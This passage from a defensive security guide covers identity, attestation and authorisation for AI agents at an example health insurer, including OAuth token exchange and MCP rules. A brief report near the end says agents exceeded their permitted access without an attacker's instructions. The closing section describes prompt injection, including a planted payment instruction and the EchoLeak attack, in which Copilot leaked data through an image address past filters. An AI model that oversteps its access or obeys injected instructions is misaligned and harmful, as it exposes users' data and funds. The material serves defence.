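For the first day, the insurer compares the two servers' answers on test claims. If the new image had failed, the second server could have gone back to the old image without a policy change. The last entry records a deliberate test of the withdrawal.

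The time limit stops new key releases, but a running server keeps any key it already has. So before the deadline, the insurer requests new evidence from both servers and confirms that neither still runs c07a…. It doesn't replace the data key, because it has no sign that the old image leaked it. With the tokeniser in place, the two-hourly restarts end and the agent regains access to the psychiatric and HIV-related claims.

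### Signs of a policy that is too loose or too strict

A policy that is too loose causes no errors. Every legitimate server gets its key, and so does a machine that shouldn't. Loose settings appear in vendors' own documentation, often as starting points or debugging aids. Intel says that the default policies of its attestation service check only whether a TEE is genuine and up to date, so any program in such a TEE would pass. The settings below would fail a simple test:

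| Setting | Who could get the key | Test that should end in a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's sample policy for Azure | Any software in a compliant AMD confidential VM that has the permitted Azure identity | Change one line of the image and request the key |
| AWS's default key policy | Anyone to whom the account grants decryption, without any evidence | Request decryption from an ordinary machine |
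| Google Cloud's debugging step | The approved program on a debug image, which allows remote login | Start the debug image |
| Red Hat's Permissive profile | Anyone who can reach the broker | Request a test secret without evidence |

The insurer runs tests like these after every policy change. It also checks each measurement in the release log against its list of approved builds, since a release to an unlisted measurement means that the policy has released a key to an unapproved build. For AWS, the security scanner Prowler can search for enclave keys whose policies grant access without an attestation condition, a fault it rates as high severity.

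A policy that is too strict locks out legitimate machines. With Trustee, the server's log would show "Access denied by policy". A new Red Hat installation starts with no reference values, so a policy that requires a match will refuse every machine until somebody adds them. New values can take several minutes to spread, so an engineer should try again before looking for another cause. According to Microsoft's documentation, Azure allows only exact comparisons. A rule that requires firmware version 8 would therefore refuse version 9, even if version 9 fixed a security hole.

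A mistake in the policy may not cause a refusal until weeks later. If somebody mistypes a measurement on Monday, servers that already have their keys work normally until they restart. If the cloud provider then restarts every machine to install new firmware, they all fail together. The insurer avoids this by restarting one model server straight after each policy change, while the other still has its key.

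## Giving each agent its own identity

Attestation lets the insurer's machines obtain their data and keys, but the claims database must also identify which agent is making each request. Many companies can't do this. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys.

### Why shared accounts and borrowed logins fail

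Suppose the insurer's claims agent, a fraud-checking agent and a nightly reporting script all use one service account for the claims database. If one of them opens 300 files without a legitimate reason, nobody can tell from the log which program did it, and disabling the account stops all three. The account also needs every permission that any of the three needs, so the claims agent can run queries that only the reporting script should run.

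The problem gets worse when many people share an agent. *Who's Asking?*, by the payments company Block, explains that such an agent's service account would need enough permissions to act for everyone, and any user could then use those permissions through the agent.

The agent could instead log in as the claims handler who assigned the work. This limits it to that person's permissions, but the log would then list the handler as ordering payments that the handler never saw. The database also couldn't apply stricter rules to the agent than to the handler. Block gives an example of where such rules are needed, which is monitoring data that an engineer may read but that the company hasn't cleared for an outside model provider. The insurer also couldn't stop the agent without locking out the handler.

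Giving each agent its own API key would distinguish the agents in the log, but a program that steals a key can use it from anywhere. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) calls fixed API keys an antipattern for agent identity because they usually last a long time and are hard to replace.

### How SPIFFE and SPIRE issue an identity

SPIFFE, which NIST lists among its candidate standards for agents, defines how to name a running program and how the program proves that name. SPIRE is open-source software that implements SPIFFE. Together they provide workload identity, a short-lived credential that a program receives after SPIRE checks facts about it.

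A SPIFFE identifier looks like a web address, for example `spiffe://insurer.example/claims/payment-agent`. The part after the double slash, `insurer.example`, is the trust domain, which covers all the systems that accept the same root key. The company chooses the path that follows, here `/claims/payment-agent`.

SPIRE has a central server and a small helper program on every machine. (SPIRE calls the helper an "agent", but it has nothing to do with AI.) They work like this:

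1. An administrator registers the program on the server. The entry contains the identifier, the machines where the program may run, and facts that the process must match, such as its user account, container image or the hash of its program file.
2. The helper proves to the server which machine it runs on, for instance with a document signed by the cloud provider or with a key in the machine's TPM. The server sends it only the entries for that machine.
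3. The program asks the helper for an identity over a local connection. The operating system's kernel tells the helper which process is calling, and the helper compares that process with the entries.
4. If one matches, the helper creates a key pair and the server signs a certificate for it. SPIFFE calls this certificate an SVID. It contains the identifier and, by default, expires after an hour.
5. The helper gets a new certificate and a new key pair when about half the time has passed.

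With these defaults, a thief who copies the private key can use it for an hour at most. If the SPIRE server fails, running programs can keep working for another 30 to 60 minutes, depending on when they last renewed. A ten-minute lifetime would limit the thief to ten minutes but leave engineers only five to ten minutes to repair the server.

The program uses its certificate in mutual TLS, where the client and server both prove their identities, rather than only the server as in ordinary TLS. Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) uses mutual TLS between an agent, a document service and a policy service, each with its own identifier, so that no service trusts a caller merely because it is on the internal network. When the insurer's agent connects to the claims database, it presents the certificate and signs the handshake with its private key. The database checks that the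 certificate leads back to the trust domain's root key and looks up the identifier in its access rules.

Mutual TLS covers only one connection. If a proxy stands between the agent and the database, the database receives the proxy's certificate. The IETF's working group on workload identity (WIMSE) is therefore standardising signatures on individual requests. In one version, the agent signs a short token for each request. The token includes the intended recipient, an expiry time and a unique number. Kasselman and colleagues warn that such signatures aren't tied to the connection, so the recipient has to check these details or an attacker could resend the request.

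None of this stops prompt injection, since an agent that follows an injected instruction still has a valid certificate.

### Giving the credential only to approved code

On a rented machine, SPIRE's usual checks rely on the operator, who may sign the document that identifies the machine and can change what the kernel of an ordinary virtual machine reports. According to the Confidential Computing Consortium's analysis of this gap, presented in *WIMSE Extensions for Trustworthy Workload Identity* (Novak, 2026), a program in a TEE must provide its own attestation evidence because it can't rely on its host to identify it. The evidence must also cover any helper that obtains credentials for the program.

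The simplest arrangement is to run the helper inside the confidential VM and have the server check the VM's evidence before it signs a certificate. Kasselman and colleagues allow TEE evidence as one of several possible checks at this point but don't require it. Because a product can follow their advice without using a TEE, a company that wants this protection has to ask for it.

Novak and Birkholz (2026), in *Trustworthy Workload Identities WIMSE Profile for Replica Workloads*, describe a different method for large numbers of identical, short-lived programs. It resembles the release of a key for model weights, except that the encrypted file is the private key of an identity:

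1. The owner chooses the identifier and works out what attestation result the approved program should produce.
2. A key store creates the identity's key pair and a wrapping key. It encrypts the private key with the wrapping key and sets a rule that only a machine with the expected result may get the wrapping key.
3. A certificate authority signs the certificate. The owner gives the certificate and the encrypted private key to the machine. Both are safe to send over an open network.
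4. The program starts in its TEE, gets the wrapping key through an attested release, and decrypts the identity's private key.

Nobody may change the rule in step 2 after the key store has set it, so new code with a different attestation result needs a new set of keys.

Novak and Birkholz want the check to tolerate minor code changes and firmware upgrades so that these don't lock programs out, but they leave open how to do this. Such tolerance is risky for an agent, because a one-line change to its prompt can look minor and still change which claims it pays.

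All copies of the program also share one private key. If one copy leaks it, the thief can impersonate every other copy, and the owner has to withdraw the credential from all of them. Novak and Birkholz suggest a separate key for each group of machines, such as one per data centre. The insurer has only one agent machine, so it uses the simpler arrangement, in which the private key never leaves the VM.

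An attested identity is harder to use through a proxy. According to the IETF's notes from a July meeting, Tirumal Reddy proposed sending attestation evidence in the headers of each web request, because attestation during a TLS connection stops at the proxy. Usama Sardar, one of the researchers who found the relay flaw in attested TLS, objected that the evidence wasn't tied to the session. Reddy replied that each request contains a unique nonce. Sardar's argument is stronger, since a nonce did not stop the relay attacks. Signing the whole request with a key that the evidence covers would be more secure.

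### When is it still the same agent?

The insurer may rewrite its agent's prompt every week and change the model every month. If each change created a new agent, one year would produce about 64 identifiers for the same job, and each would need its own permissions. If the agent kept the same identifier through every change, a new model would inherit the right to order payments even if it was worse than the old one, and the log might not show which model had ordered which payment.

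Giving each agent its own identity is difficult partly because "the agent" can mean several things. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the trained model, the configured agent (its prompt, tools and credentials), the running process, and the authority that a person has given it. One model can serve many agents, and one agent configuration can run as thousands of processes at once.

In the IETF's *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture*, Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig (2025) defined a workload as a running instance of software. Their July 2026 slides, *WISME Architecture*, list a distinction between a workload and a workload instance among the recent changes. Kasselman and colleagues require each agent to have exactly one workload identifier, which must stay the same for as long as the identity exists, but they don't say which changes end that identity.

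A company therefore has to make its own rule. This one keeps the history together without letting permissions drift:

| What changes | Identifier | Permissions | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Keep | Keep after the new model passes the same tests | Add the version to every entry, so that a bad decision leads back to a model |
| Prompt | Keep, unless the purpose changes | Keep after a review | Store a hash of each version |
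| Tools | Keep, unless the purpose changes | Review, because a new tool can make old permissions more dangerous | Store the tool list with each version |
| User | Keep | Depend on the user as well as the agent | Name both in every entry |
| Purpose or owner | Replace | Start again from none | Close the old record and link to the new one |

The versions can go in a separate record, so the identifier in the access rules stays short and stable. Novak notes that each credential already has a unique number, which an auditor could use to look up the software behind it.

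A company also has to choose how long each identifier lasts. An identifier that lasts for one task suits an agent that exists for a few minutes. Its permissions can be limited to a single claim, and a stolen credential soon becomes useless. But the insurer handles 5,000 claims a day, so it would create more than a million identifiers a year, and anyone investigating a pattern of odd payments would have to link them. An identifier that lasts for the agent's lifetime makes that investigation easy, but its permissions tend to grow, because people add access for new jobs and rarely remove it. A company can get most of the benefits of both by combining a lifetime identifier with credentials that last an hour or less and a task number in every log entry.

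None of this helps much if one process contains many agents. A hosted service might run agents for a hundred customers inside the same program, and SPIRE's process check would then give them all the same identity. A company can avoid this by running each agent as a separate process, which uses more memory. At the July meeting, one participant objected to the premise that agents are workloads, citing an agent that has only a client ID and a secret. Another opposed the proposal by Kasselman and colleagues because it mixed up the definitions.

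### Extending existing standards or building new ones

Kasselman and colleagues, who work at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, think existing standards cover most of what agents need. They combine SPIFFE or WIMSE for identity with OAuth for access, and define no new protocol. In *Assembly Required*, their co-author Lombardo recalls that each standards group had been looking at agents from its own perspective, although the identity community had spent about two decades building suitable tools. South warns that if every vendor invents its own agent identity system, developers will have to repeat the same integration work and security teams will face different weaknesses in each system.

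Block provides some evidence that this approach works in practice. When one of its agents calls an internal service for an engineer after the original session has ended, a standard OAuth exchange produces a token that names both the engineer and the software. The software's name comes from its workload identity, so the service can tell whether the engineer or a tool made the request. Block is still extending the system to more of its services, and it gives no figures for speed or incidents prevented. It also controls both ends of every call, which makes this much easier than it would be between companies.

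*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) argues for a new protocol, the Agent Identity Protocol, and makes three objections to SPIFFE: it needs its own servers and certificate authorities, it issues certificates too slowly for agents that exist only briefly, and the identity an agent uses for an MCP call has no counterpart in Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol agents use to give each other tasks.

AIP has two kinds of identifier. A long-lived agent gets one based on a web domain, such as `aip:web:insurer.example/claims-agent`, which anyone can use to fetch a signed file with the agent's public keys and an expiry date. A short-lived agent's identifier is its public key. The agent that starts it creates the key pair, so nobody has to register anything. Changing the key would change the identity, which normally lapses within minutes. AIP relies mainly on tokens that last less than an hour, with an optional list of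 withdrawn keys for riskier uses.

Prakash measured AIP on one computer:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Checking a simple token | 0.049 ms in Rust, 0.189 ms in Python |
| An MCP call over a local connection, 100 runs | 0.523 ms with a simple token, 0.301 ms with no authentication |
| One agent passing a task to another, with live answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, 10 runs | AIP took 2.35 ms of 2,749 ms, or 0.086% |
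| Six kinds of attack, 100 attempts each | AIP rejected all 600; ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six kinds |

The measured times are too short to be a reason to avoid AIP, although a service that has to fetch an agent's file over the internet will wait longer than in these tests. The attack results are weaker evidence, because repeating a fixed check a hundred times adds little information, and the two attacks that only AIP stopped break rules that only AIP has, such as its limit on how many times agents may pass a task along.

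Some objections to SPIFFE are stronger than others. The cost of running servers matters to a small company, but less to the insurer, which already runs verifiers and key brokers. Prakash doesn't measure how long SPIFFE takes to issue a certificate, so the claim about short-lived agents is untested. There does seem to be a gap between MCP and A2A, but an addition to the existing standards could close it.

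AIP also lacks an equivalent of SPIRE's checks on the machine and the process, which the insurer needs. It proves only that a caller holds a certain key. Prakash accepts that SPIFFE gives stronger guarantees for long-running services inside a Kubernetes cluster, partly because of hardware attestation. The agent signs its AIP file with its own key, so someone who took over the web domain could publish a file with a different key and sign it with that key. Only a service that already knew the right key would notice.

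Otsuka and colleagues partly agree with each camp. They rate SPIFFE and WIMSE as the only ready-to-use option among the standards they reviewed, but also argue that agents need identity systems designed from first principles, because an agent can be copied and can act differently on the same input. The first finding is more useful to a company that has to choose now. SPIFFE already runs in production at Uber, Stripe and Netflix, according to Prakash, and the secrets manager Vault has accepted SPIFFE identities since version 1.21.

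### Where the drafts stand

A buyer can't yet ask for compliance with a finished standard on agent identity. The WIMSE group adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and by September 2026 had replaced it with its own version. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which can still change. Prakash had criticised an earlier version for leaving its security section unwritten, as had Otsuka and colleagues. In the July version, that section is two short paragraphs that mostly refer readers to other documents.

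The more basic WIMSE drafts are further along. At the July meeting, the credentials draft was in its last call for comments within the group, and its editors hoped to finish it before the next meeting, in San Francisco. The drafts on identifiers, mutual TLS and request signatures were close behind. Attestation is at a much earlier stage. IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* shows that, as of June, the proposals for putting evidence into identity tokens or passing it along a chain came from individuals, not the group.

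### Chains of agents

An agent that starts another agent often shares its credentials with the new one. Karthik Rampalli told the July meeting that, to the services the agents call, every request then appears to come from the first agent. Even a credential that requires a private key is easy to share if the second agent runs inside the first one's process. Giving each agent a separate identity solves this part of the problem, and both SPIFFE and AIP can provide one.

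Attestation is harder across a chain of agents. Suppose the insurer's agent sends foreign-language letters to a translation agent at another company, which passes handwritten pages to a third company's agent. The insurer can check the translation agent's evidence before sending anything, but its customers' diagnoses also reach the third company's machine, which the insurer has never checked.

It could rely on the translation agent to check the next machine. This works only if the translation agent's measurement covers both the checking code and the list of software that code accepts. Otherwise the translation company could add anything to the list without changing the agent's evidence.

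The insurer could also collect evidence from both machines itself. It would then need proof that the machines belong to the same chain, because the translation company could show evidence from a well-protected machine and send the pages to a different one. Proving this is harder than linking a CPU's report to a GPU's, because the companies' machines may use different chips with different report formats, and the chain may change from one task to the next.

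Each check also takes time. Sharma (2026), in *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, puts a remote attestation at more than 200 milliseconds, so six agents checking each other one after another would take more than a second before starting work. Sharma's design ties an agent's SPIFFE identity and its TEE measurement to each permission, and in a healthcare example it repeats the attestation only every 60 seconds. That saves time, but a change to the machine just after a check could go unnoticed for almost a minute. Sharma has not tested the design on production hardware.

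Forough and colleagues list attestation across several agents as an open problem, and found no established framework that covers a whole chain.

The insurer decides that its claims agent may not call other agents. Claims handlers deal with the letters it can't read.

### The insurer's record for its claims agent

The insurer runs a SPIRE server on its own hardware, next to its verifiers. The helper is part of the agent's disk image, and so are the prompt and the list of tools, so a change to any of them changes the measurement. The server signs a certificate only after the verifier has accepted the VM's evidence. The insurer keeps this record for the agent:

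| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | `spiffe://insurer.example/claims/payment-agent` |
| Owner | The insurer's EU health insurance company; the head of claims, with a named deputy |
| Purpose | Assess medical claims and order payments of up to €1,000 |
| Agent software | Measurement 7ad2…, with prompt version 14 |
| Model | Hashes of the public and extra weights; server image e58b… |
| Tools | Claims database search, version 3; payment order, version 2 |
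| Credential | Expires after one hour |
| Record | Expires after 90 days unless the owner renews it |

The owner field names a legal entity as well as a person. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current protocols can show that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but can't establish who is legally responsible for it. The entry doesn't establish that either, but it gives a regulator or customer someone to contact first.

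The expiry date on the record cuts off forgotten agents. If the head of claims leaves and nobody renews the record, the server stops issuing certificates and the agent loses access within an hour. The insurer sends reminders to the deputy as well, because an unexpected expiry would stop thousands of claims.

The insurer runs three checks before it closes the old shared account. It starts the agent from an image with one line of the prompt changed, and the server does not issue a certificate. It deletes a test agent's record, and that agent loses access when its certificate expires, while the claims agent keeps working. It also searches the database log for requests without an agent identifier and finds that the nightly reporting script still uses the old account.

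A month later, an engineer wants to give the claims agent a tool for emailing customers. The purpose field doesn't cover this, and an agent that can both read diagnoses and send email is an obvious target for prompt injection. The head of claims registers a separate letter-writing agent instead, with its own identifier and no access to medical documents or payments.

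## Passing a user's authority to an agent

The claims agent can now prove its identity to the claims database. The database must also identify the user whose authority the agent carries. If one of the insurer's claims handlers may see dental claims but not psychiatric ones, an agent working for that handler shouldn't see psychiatric claims either.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, RFC 8693), an IETF standard, distinguishes two ways to pass on a user's rights. With impersonation, the agent gets some or all of the user's rights, and the service can't tell the agent from the user. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the service sees that it is acting for the user. South recommends replacing impersonation with delegation.

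### How OAuth gives an agent limited access

OAuth lets a user give a program limited access to a service without sharing a password. The program, called the client, gets an access token from a login service called the authorisation server. In the usual version, a claims handler would connect the agent to the claims database like this:

1. The agent creates a random secret and hashes it. It then sends the handler's browser to the login service with the hash, the name of the database and a list of the permissions it wants.
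2. The handler logs in, reads what the agent is asking for, and consents.
3. The login service sends the browser back to the agent with an authorisation code, which works once and expires quickly.
4. The agent sends the code and its original secret directly to the login service.
5. The login service hashes the secret and compares the result with the hash from step 1. If they match, it issues an access token.
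6. The agent includes the token in every request to the database.

The secret and its hash form a protection called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). Malicious software might copy the code as it passes through the browser, but no one can redeem the code without the secret.

The token's scope lists what its holder may do, such as read claims, and its audience is the service that should accept it. A client can request several scopes and audiences at once, but Jones and colleagues warn that the resulting token covers every requested scope at every requested service. Suppose the agent needs to read the claims database and write to a document archive. If it requests both scopes for both services in one token, it could also write to the claims database.

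### What MCP requires

The version of MCP in force in December 2026 is 2026-07-28, named after its release date. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional. Programs that support it over web connections should follow a set of rules based on OAuth 2.1, while tools running on the user's own computer take their credentials from that computer's settings. These are the main rules:

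| Who | Requirement | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Use PKCE, and stop if the authorisation server doesn't advertise support for it | A thief redeeming a stolen code |
| Client | Name the MCP server in both the authorisation request and the token request | A token that works at other services |
| Client | Record which authorisation server it chose, and compare that with any name in the response | A dishonest authorisation server collecting codes from an honest one |
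| Client | Send tokens in a request header, never in a web address | Tokens ending up in browser histories and ordinary logs |
| Server | Publish the location of its authorisation server | Clients having to guess where to log in |
| Server | Accept only tokens issued for itself | Another service reusing a token it has received |
| Server | Never pass a client's token on to another service | Services accepting tokens that were meant for others |

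The July version also ties a client's credentials to the authorisation server that issued them, according to the changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If a tool moves to a different authorisation server, the client has to register again.

Some of the protections depend on the authorisation server. It should identify itself in its response but doesn't have to. If the response omits this identity and the server hasn't advertised that it would include it, the client continues without that check. Naming the MCP server in a request helps only if the authorisation server supports the feature. A company should therefore test its authorisation server as well as its MCP software.

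The rules also let permissions build up. When a token lacks a scope, the server should refuse the request and list the scopes the request needs. The client then asks for a new token with those scopes plus the ones it had before. Over a day, a busy agent could collect more permissions than any single task needs.

Authorisation is optional, so many servers may have none. Prakash cites a 2025 scan in which the security company Knostic found that all of the roughly 2,000 MCP servers it checked lacked authentication.

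### Why a server must not pass on a token

Suppose the insurer adds an address-checking tool from another company, and the agent sends the tool a token signed by the insurer's login service. If the claims database accepted any token with that signature, the tool's owner could send the token to the database and read claims. The database prevents this by checking that the token's audience field names the database.

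A server that forwards a client's token to a second service relies on that service not checking the token's audience. The call would also appear in the second service's log as if the agent had made it directly. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) therefore requires the server to use a separate token, issued by the second service's authorisation server.

In a related attack, known as the confused deputy problem, an attacker tricks a server into using its own access on the attacker's behalf. Suppose an MCP server connects many clients to a calendar service but uses a single client ID for all of them. Once a user has approved that ID, the calendar service may skip the consent screen, even if the next request comes from an attacker's client. The MCP server must therefore ask the user to approve each new client that registers with it.

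### Exchanging tokens at the insurer

The handler logs in once, and for each claim the claims agent exchanges the handler's token for a short-lived one. The agent can't ask the handler to log in for every claim because it works through batches while the handler does something else.

The agent's request to the login service contains two tokens. The subject token represents the handler, and the actor token represents the agent, using its own workload identity. The agent also names the service and the scope it needs. The login service checks both tokens and issues this one:

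```
{
  "iss": "login.insurer.example",
  "sub": "handler-417",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://insurer.example/claims/payment-agent" },
  "aud": "claims-database",
  "scope": "claims.read contact.read",
  "iat": 1796119200,
  "exp": 1796119500
}
```

The token, issued by the login service (`iss`), identifies the agent (`act`) as acting for handler 417 (`sub`). It works only at the claims database (`aud`), where it lets the agent read claims and contact details. The last two fields, in seconds since the start of 1970, make the token valid from 10:00 to 10:05 UTC on 1 December 2026. The database can check the handler's permissions and the agent's separately, and log both. To order a payment, the agent needs another token, with the payment service as its audience.

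The agent has to include the actor token, because a request with only a subject token can't produce delegation. If the login service accepted such a request, the new token would name only the handler, and the agent would be impersonating the handler.

The login service also has to authenticate whoever requests the exchange. Otherwise, someone with one stolen token could exchange it for others. To help with this, the handler's token can include a `may_act` field that names the agent allowed to act for the handler.

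The insurer had barred its claims agent from calling other agents, partly because it couldn't check other companies' machines. It now makes an exception for its own letter-writing agent, which runs on a machine that the insurer attests itself. The claims agent sends a claim number and a decision code to the letter-writing agent, which looks up the customer's address.

For this, the claims agent exchanges its database token for a narrower one that has the letter-writing agent as its audience. The letter-writing agent then exchanges that token for one it can use at the database:

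```
{
  "iss": "login.insurer.example",
  "sub": "handler-417",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://insurer.example/claims/letter-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "spiffe://insurer.example/claims/payment-agent" }
  },
  "aud": "claims-database",
  "scope": "contact.read",
  "iat": 1796119320,
  "exp": 1796119440
}
```

The outer `act` field identifies the current agent, and the inner one identifies the agent that passed on the task. The new token can't be used to read claims and expires after two minutes, a minute before the claims agent's token.

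RFC 8693 doesn't require the new token to be narrower or to expire sooner than the old one. It leaves those decisions to the authorisation server, where the insurer sets its own rules. The login service refuses any scope the old token lacks, any later expiry time and any third agent.

### Tokens tied to a key

Without further protection, these are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. The IETF has standardised two ways to tie a token to a private key, so a copy of the token doesn't work without the key.

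With DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), the token contains a hash of the client's public key. The client signs a proof for each request with the matching private key. The proof covers the token, the request's address and type, the time and a unique number.

With mutual TLS, the token contains a hash of the client's certificate. The service accepts the token only over a connection opened with that certificate, and opening the connection requires the certificate's private key.

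| What the attacker has | Bearer token | DPoP token | Mutual TLS token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the token, for instance from a log | Can use it from anywhere until it expires | Can't use it | Can't use it |
| A copy of one complete request | Can use the token for other requests too | Can send the same type of request to the same address, but only briefly and only if the service doesn't reject repeated proofs | Can't use it |
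| The token and the private key | Can use the token until it expires | The same | The same |
| A prompt injection that the agent follows | The agent makes the request itself, with a valid token | The same, with a valid proof | The same, over a valid connection |

The DPoP proof doesn't cover the body of the request, so an attacker who copied a payment request could change the amount or the account and send it again, unless the service rejected the repeated proof. A payment service that uses DPoP should therefore keep a list of recent proof identifiers.

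Mutual TLS doesn't have this problem, but if the database is behind a proxy, it has to trust the proxy to report which certificate the agent used. DPoP proofs can pass through a proxy unchanged.

MCP's authorisation rules require the header format for bearer tokens and don't list mutual TLS or DPoP among the standards they are based on. Mutual TLS tokens also use that format, so they fit into MCP more easily than DPoP tokens, which need a different one.

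The insurer chooses mutual TLS because its agents already have certificates and connect to the database directly. SPIRE renews each certificate about every half hour, and the agent then needs a new token. This hardly matters because the agent already gets new tokens for every claim.

### Letting the identity provider decide

In standard MCP authorisation, each employee approves each tool separately. Model Context Protocol lists several problems this causes for companies. New employees have to connect services one by one, the security team has no central control or record, and someone can connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake.

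A company can instead let its identity provider, the service that employees use to log in, decide which tools each person's agents may reach. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, describe how to do this across different companies' applications, a method known as Cross App Access:

1. The employee logs in, and the identity provider gives the application a signed statement of who the employee is.
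2. The application exchanges this statement for a grant addressed to the other service's authorisation server. The grant names the employee and the application, and has an expiry time and a unique number.
3. The other service's authorisation server checks the grant against its own rules and issues an access token.

The employee doesn't see a consent screen. The other service can still refuse the grant or allow less than it asks for.

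Le Fil IA's *Contrôler l'accès des agents IA avec Okta Cross App Access* (2026) reports tests with the identity provider Okta and Amazon's AgentCore, a service for running agents. Cross App Access added about 0.6 seconds, or 2%, to a request that took about 30 seconds. After an administrator withdrew a user's access to the agent, Okta refused new requests within about a second, and existing tokens expired in under five minutes.

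Central grants suit companies better than user-by-user consent. The data usually belongs to the company, and employees who see many consent screens tend to approve them without reading. But the screens do show users what access they are giving an agent. With central grants, an administrator's mistake can affect a whole department before anyone notices. A central grant also shows only that the agent may act for the employee, not that the employee asked for a particular task. For consumer services, where the data belongs to the user, South still regards individual consent as the main method.

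The MCP extension for central grants became stable in June 2026, but the IETF draft it relies on is unfinished. Version 04, from 21 May, was still a working group document in October and was due to expire on 22 November. It builds on a more general draft about passing identity between organisations. That draft is further along, and the IETF asked for final comments on it by 11 May.

Companies are adopting the method anyway. Okta was the first identity provider to support the MCP extension, and Anthropic and Microsoft added it to Claude and Visual Studio Code. The first tools to support it included Asana, Figma and Linear. Atlassian was also listed, but it described its version as a private beta, so being listed doesn't always mean that support is mature.

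In November, Okta began accepting agents and employees registered with other identity providers, including Ping, Descope and Oracle, according to クラウド Watch's *Okta、「Okta for AI Agents」の複数サードパーティ製IdPの標準対応を発表* (2026). FinWave Japan's *Okta、「Okta for AI Agents」で他社IdPの標準対応を本日から提供* (2026) gives the example of a company that buys another and wants to use the acquired company's agents straight away. Okta checks the other provider's token, issues a short-lived one of its own, and logs both the employee and the agent.

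### Chains of several agents

Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth handles one handover well but not a chain of them. Prakash goes further and writes that token exchange keeps no record of the original chain. This is too strong, because the nested `act` fields can provide one, as in the letter-writing agent's token. But the record has limits:

- The authorisation server decides whether to include it.
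- Services may use only the current agent in access decisions. Under RFC 8693, the database can't refuse a request because an earlier agent in the chain was untrustworthy.
- An agent can't narrow a token itself, so every handover needs a call to an authorisation server. Between companies, those servers must first agree to trust each other.

McGuinness (2026) says existing standards have no consistent way to represent the acting agent across different kinds of token, and proposes one in the draft *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*.

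Another approach is a token whose permissions the holder can narrow without contacting a server. Macaroons, a format from 2014, allow this, but any service that can check a macaroon also has the secret needed to forge one. Biscuit, a newer format, avoids this problem by using public-key signatures, and Prakash's AIP uses Biscuit for chains of agents.

In AIP, the person or system that starts the task signs the first block of the token. This block sets the permissions, a spending limit, an expiry time and the maximum number of handovers. Each agent that passes on the task adds a signed block with the next agent's name, the purpose and the permissions granted. If an agent adds a permission that the previous block lacks, the token fails verification. The last agent can add a block that records the result and the cost.

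In Prakash's tests, each handover added 340–380 bytes, so five would add 1.7–1.9 KB. Checking a token with five handovers took less than a millisecond. The 0.6 seconds for Cross App Access isn't directly comparable, because it was measured in a cloud service with calls between several systems, while Prakash's tests ran on one computer.

These tokens stop an agent from passing on more authority than it has, but an agent that follows an injected instruction could still pass all of its authority to another agent. With token exchange, the login service can enforce narrower permissions at each handover and keep a record. The insurer controls both of its agents and the login service, so it has little reason to use AIP. Chained tokens would be more useful between companies that don't share an authorisation server.

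### Testing the insurer's tokens

Before the agents handle real claims, the insurer tries three requests that should fail. It asks for a token exchange without an actor token, asks for `claims.read` on behalf of the letter-writing agent, and sends a copied token to the database from a machine that lacks the agent's certificate. The login service refuses the first two requests, and the database refuses the third.

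The engineers then send the database token to the payment service, which accepts it. The service had checked the token's signature and expiry time but not its audience or scope, so any program with a token for the claims database could have ordered payments. Ordinary use would never have revealed this, because the claims agent always sent the right token. The engineers add both checks and search the payment log for earlier requests whose tokens had the wrong audience.

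## Authorising each tool call and guarding credentials

The payment service now rejects tokens issued for other services, but an agent with a valid token can still order a payment it shouldn't. Suppose a customer hides a sentence in a medical letter telling the agent to pay €900 to an account abroad. If the agent follows it, the order comes from approved software with a valid certificate and token, and stays under the €1,000 limit. Attestation and identity checks don't prevent this payment because they don't examine why the agent requested it.

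### EchoLeak and what followed

The best-known case is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which could read whatever its user could read. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack worked. An attacker sent an employee an ordinary-looking email that contained instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal files. It then followed the instructions and put confidential details into the web address of an image. The employee's program loaded the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker. The attack got past a classifier for injected instructions, a filter for outside links and a list of permitted websites.

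The research team Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. Neither knew of any real attacks. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while it scored 7.5 in the US National Vulnerability Database.

Researchers have kept finding new ways to attack Microsoft Copilot. In June 2026, *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) reported an attack that needed one click. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* covered another in August. On 3 December, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three more that needed no clicks. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that these attacks sent data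 out through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code. Microsoft patched all three between 17 September and 15 November, and the researchers knew of no cases where they had been used in real attacks.

Agents have also exceeded their permitted access without an attacker's instructions. The evaluation group METR found this when it investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

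### A checkpoint outside the model

A company can tell its model never to pay more than €1,000, but an attacker can use a letter to tell the model to ignore that rule. A policy enforcement point is a separate program that allows or refuses each tool call. It compares the amount with the limit as two numbers, so nothing the attacker writes can change the result.

It handles a call like this:

1. **Receive the call.** The agent sends the tool's name and the arguments, such as an amount and an account, to the enforcement point. The tool itself hasn't done anything yet.
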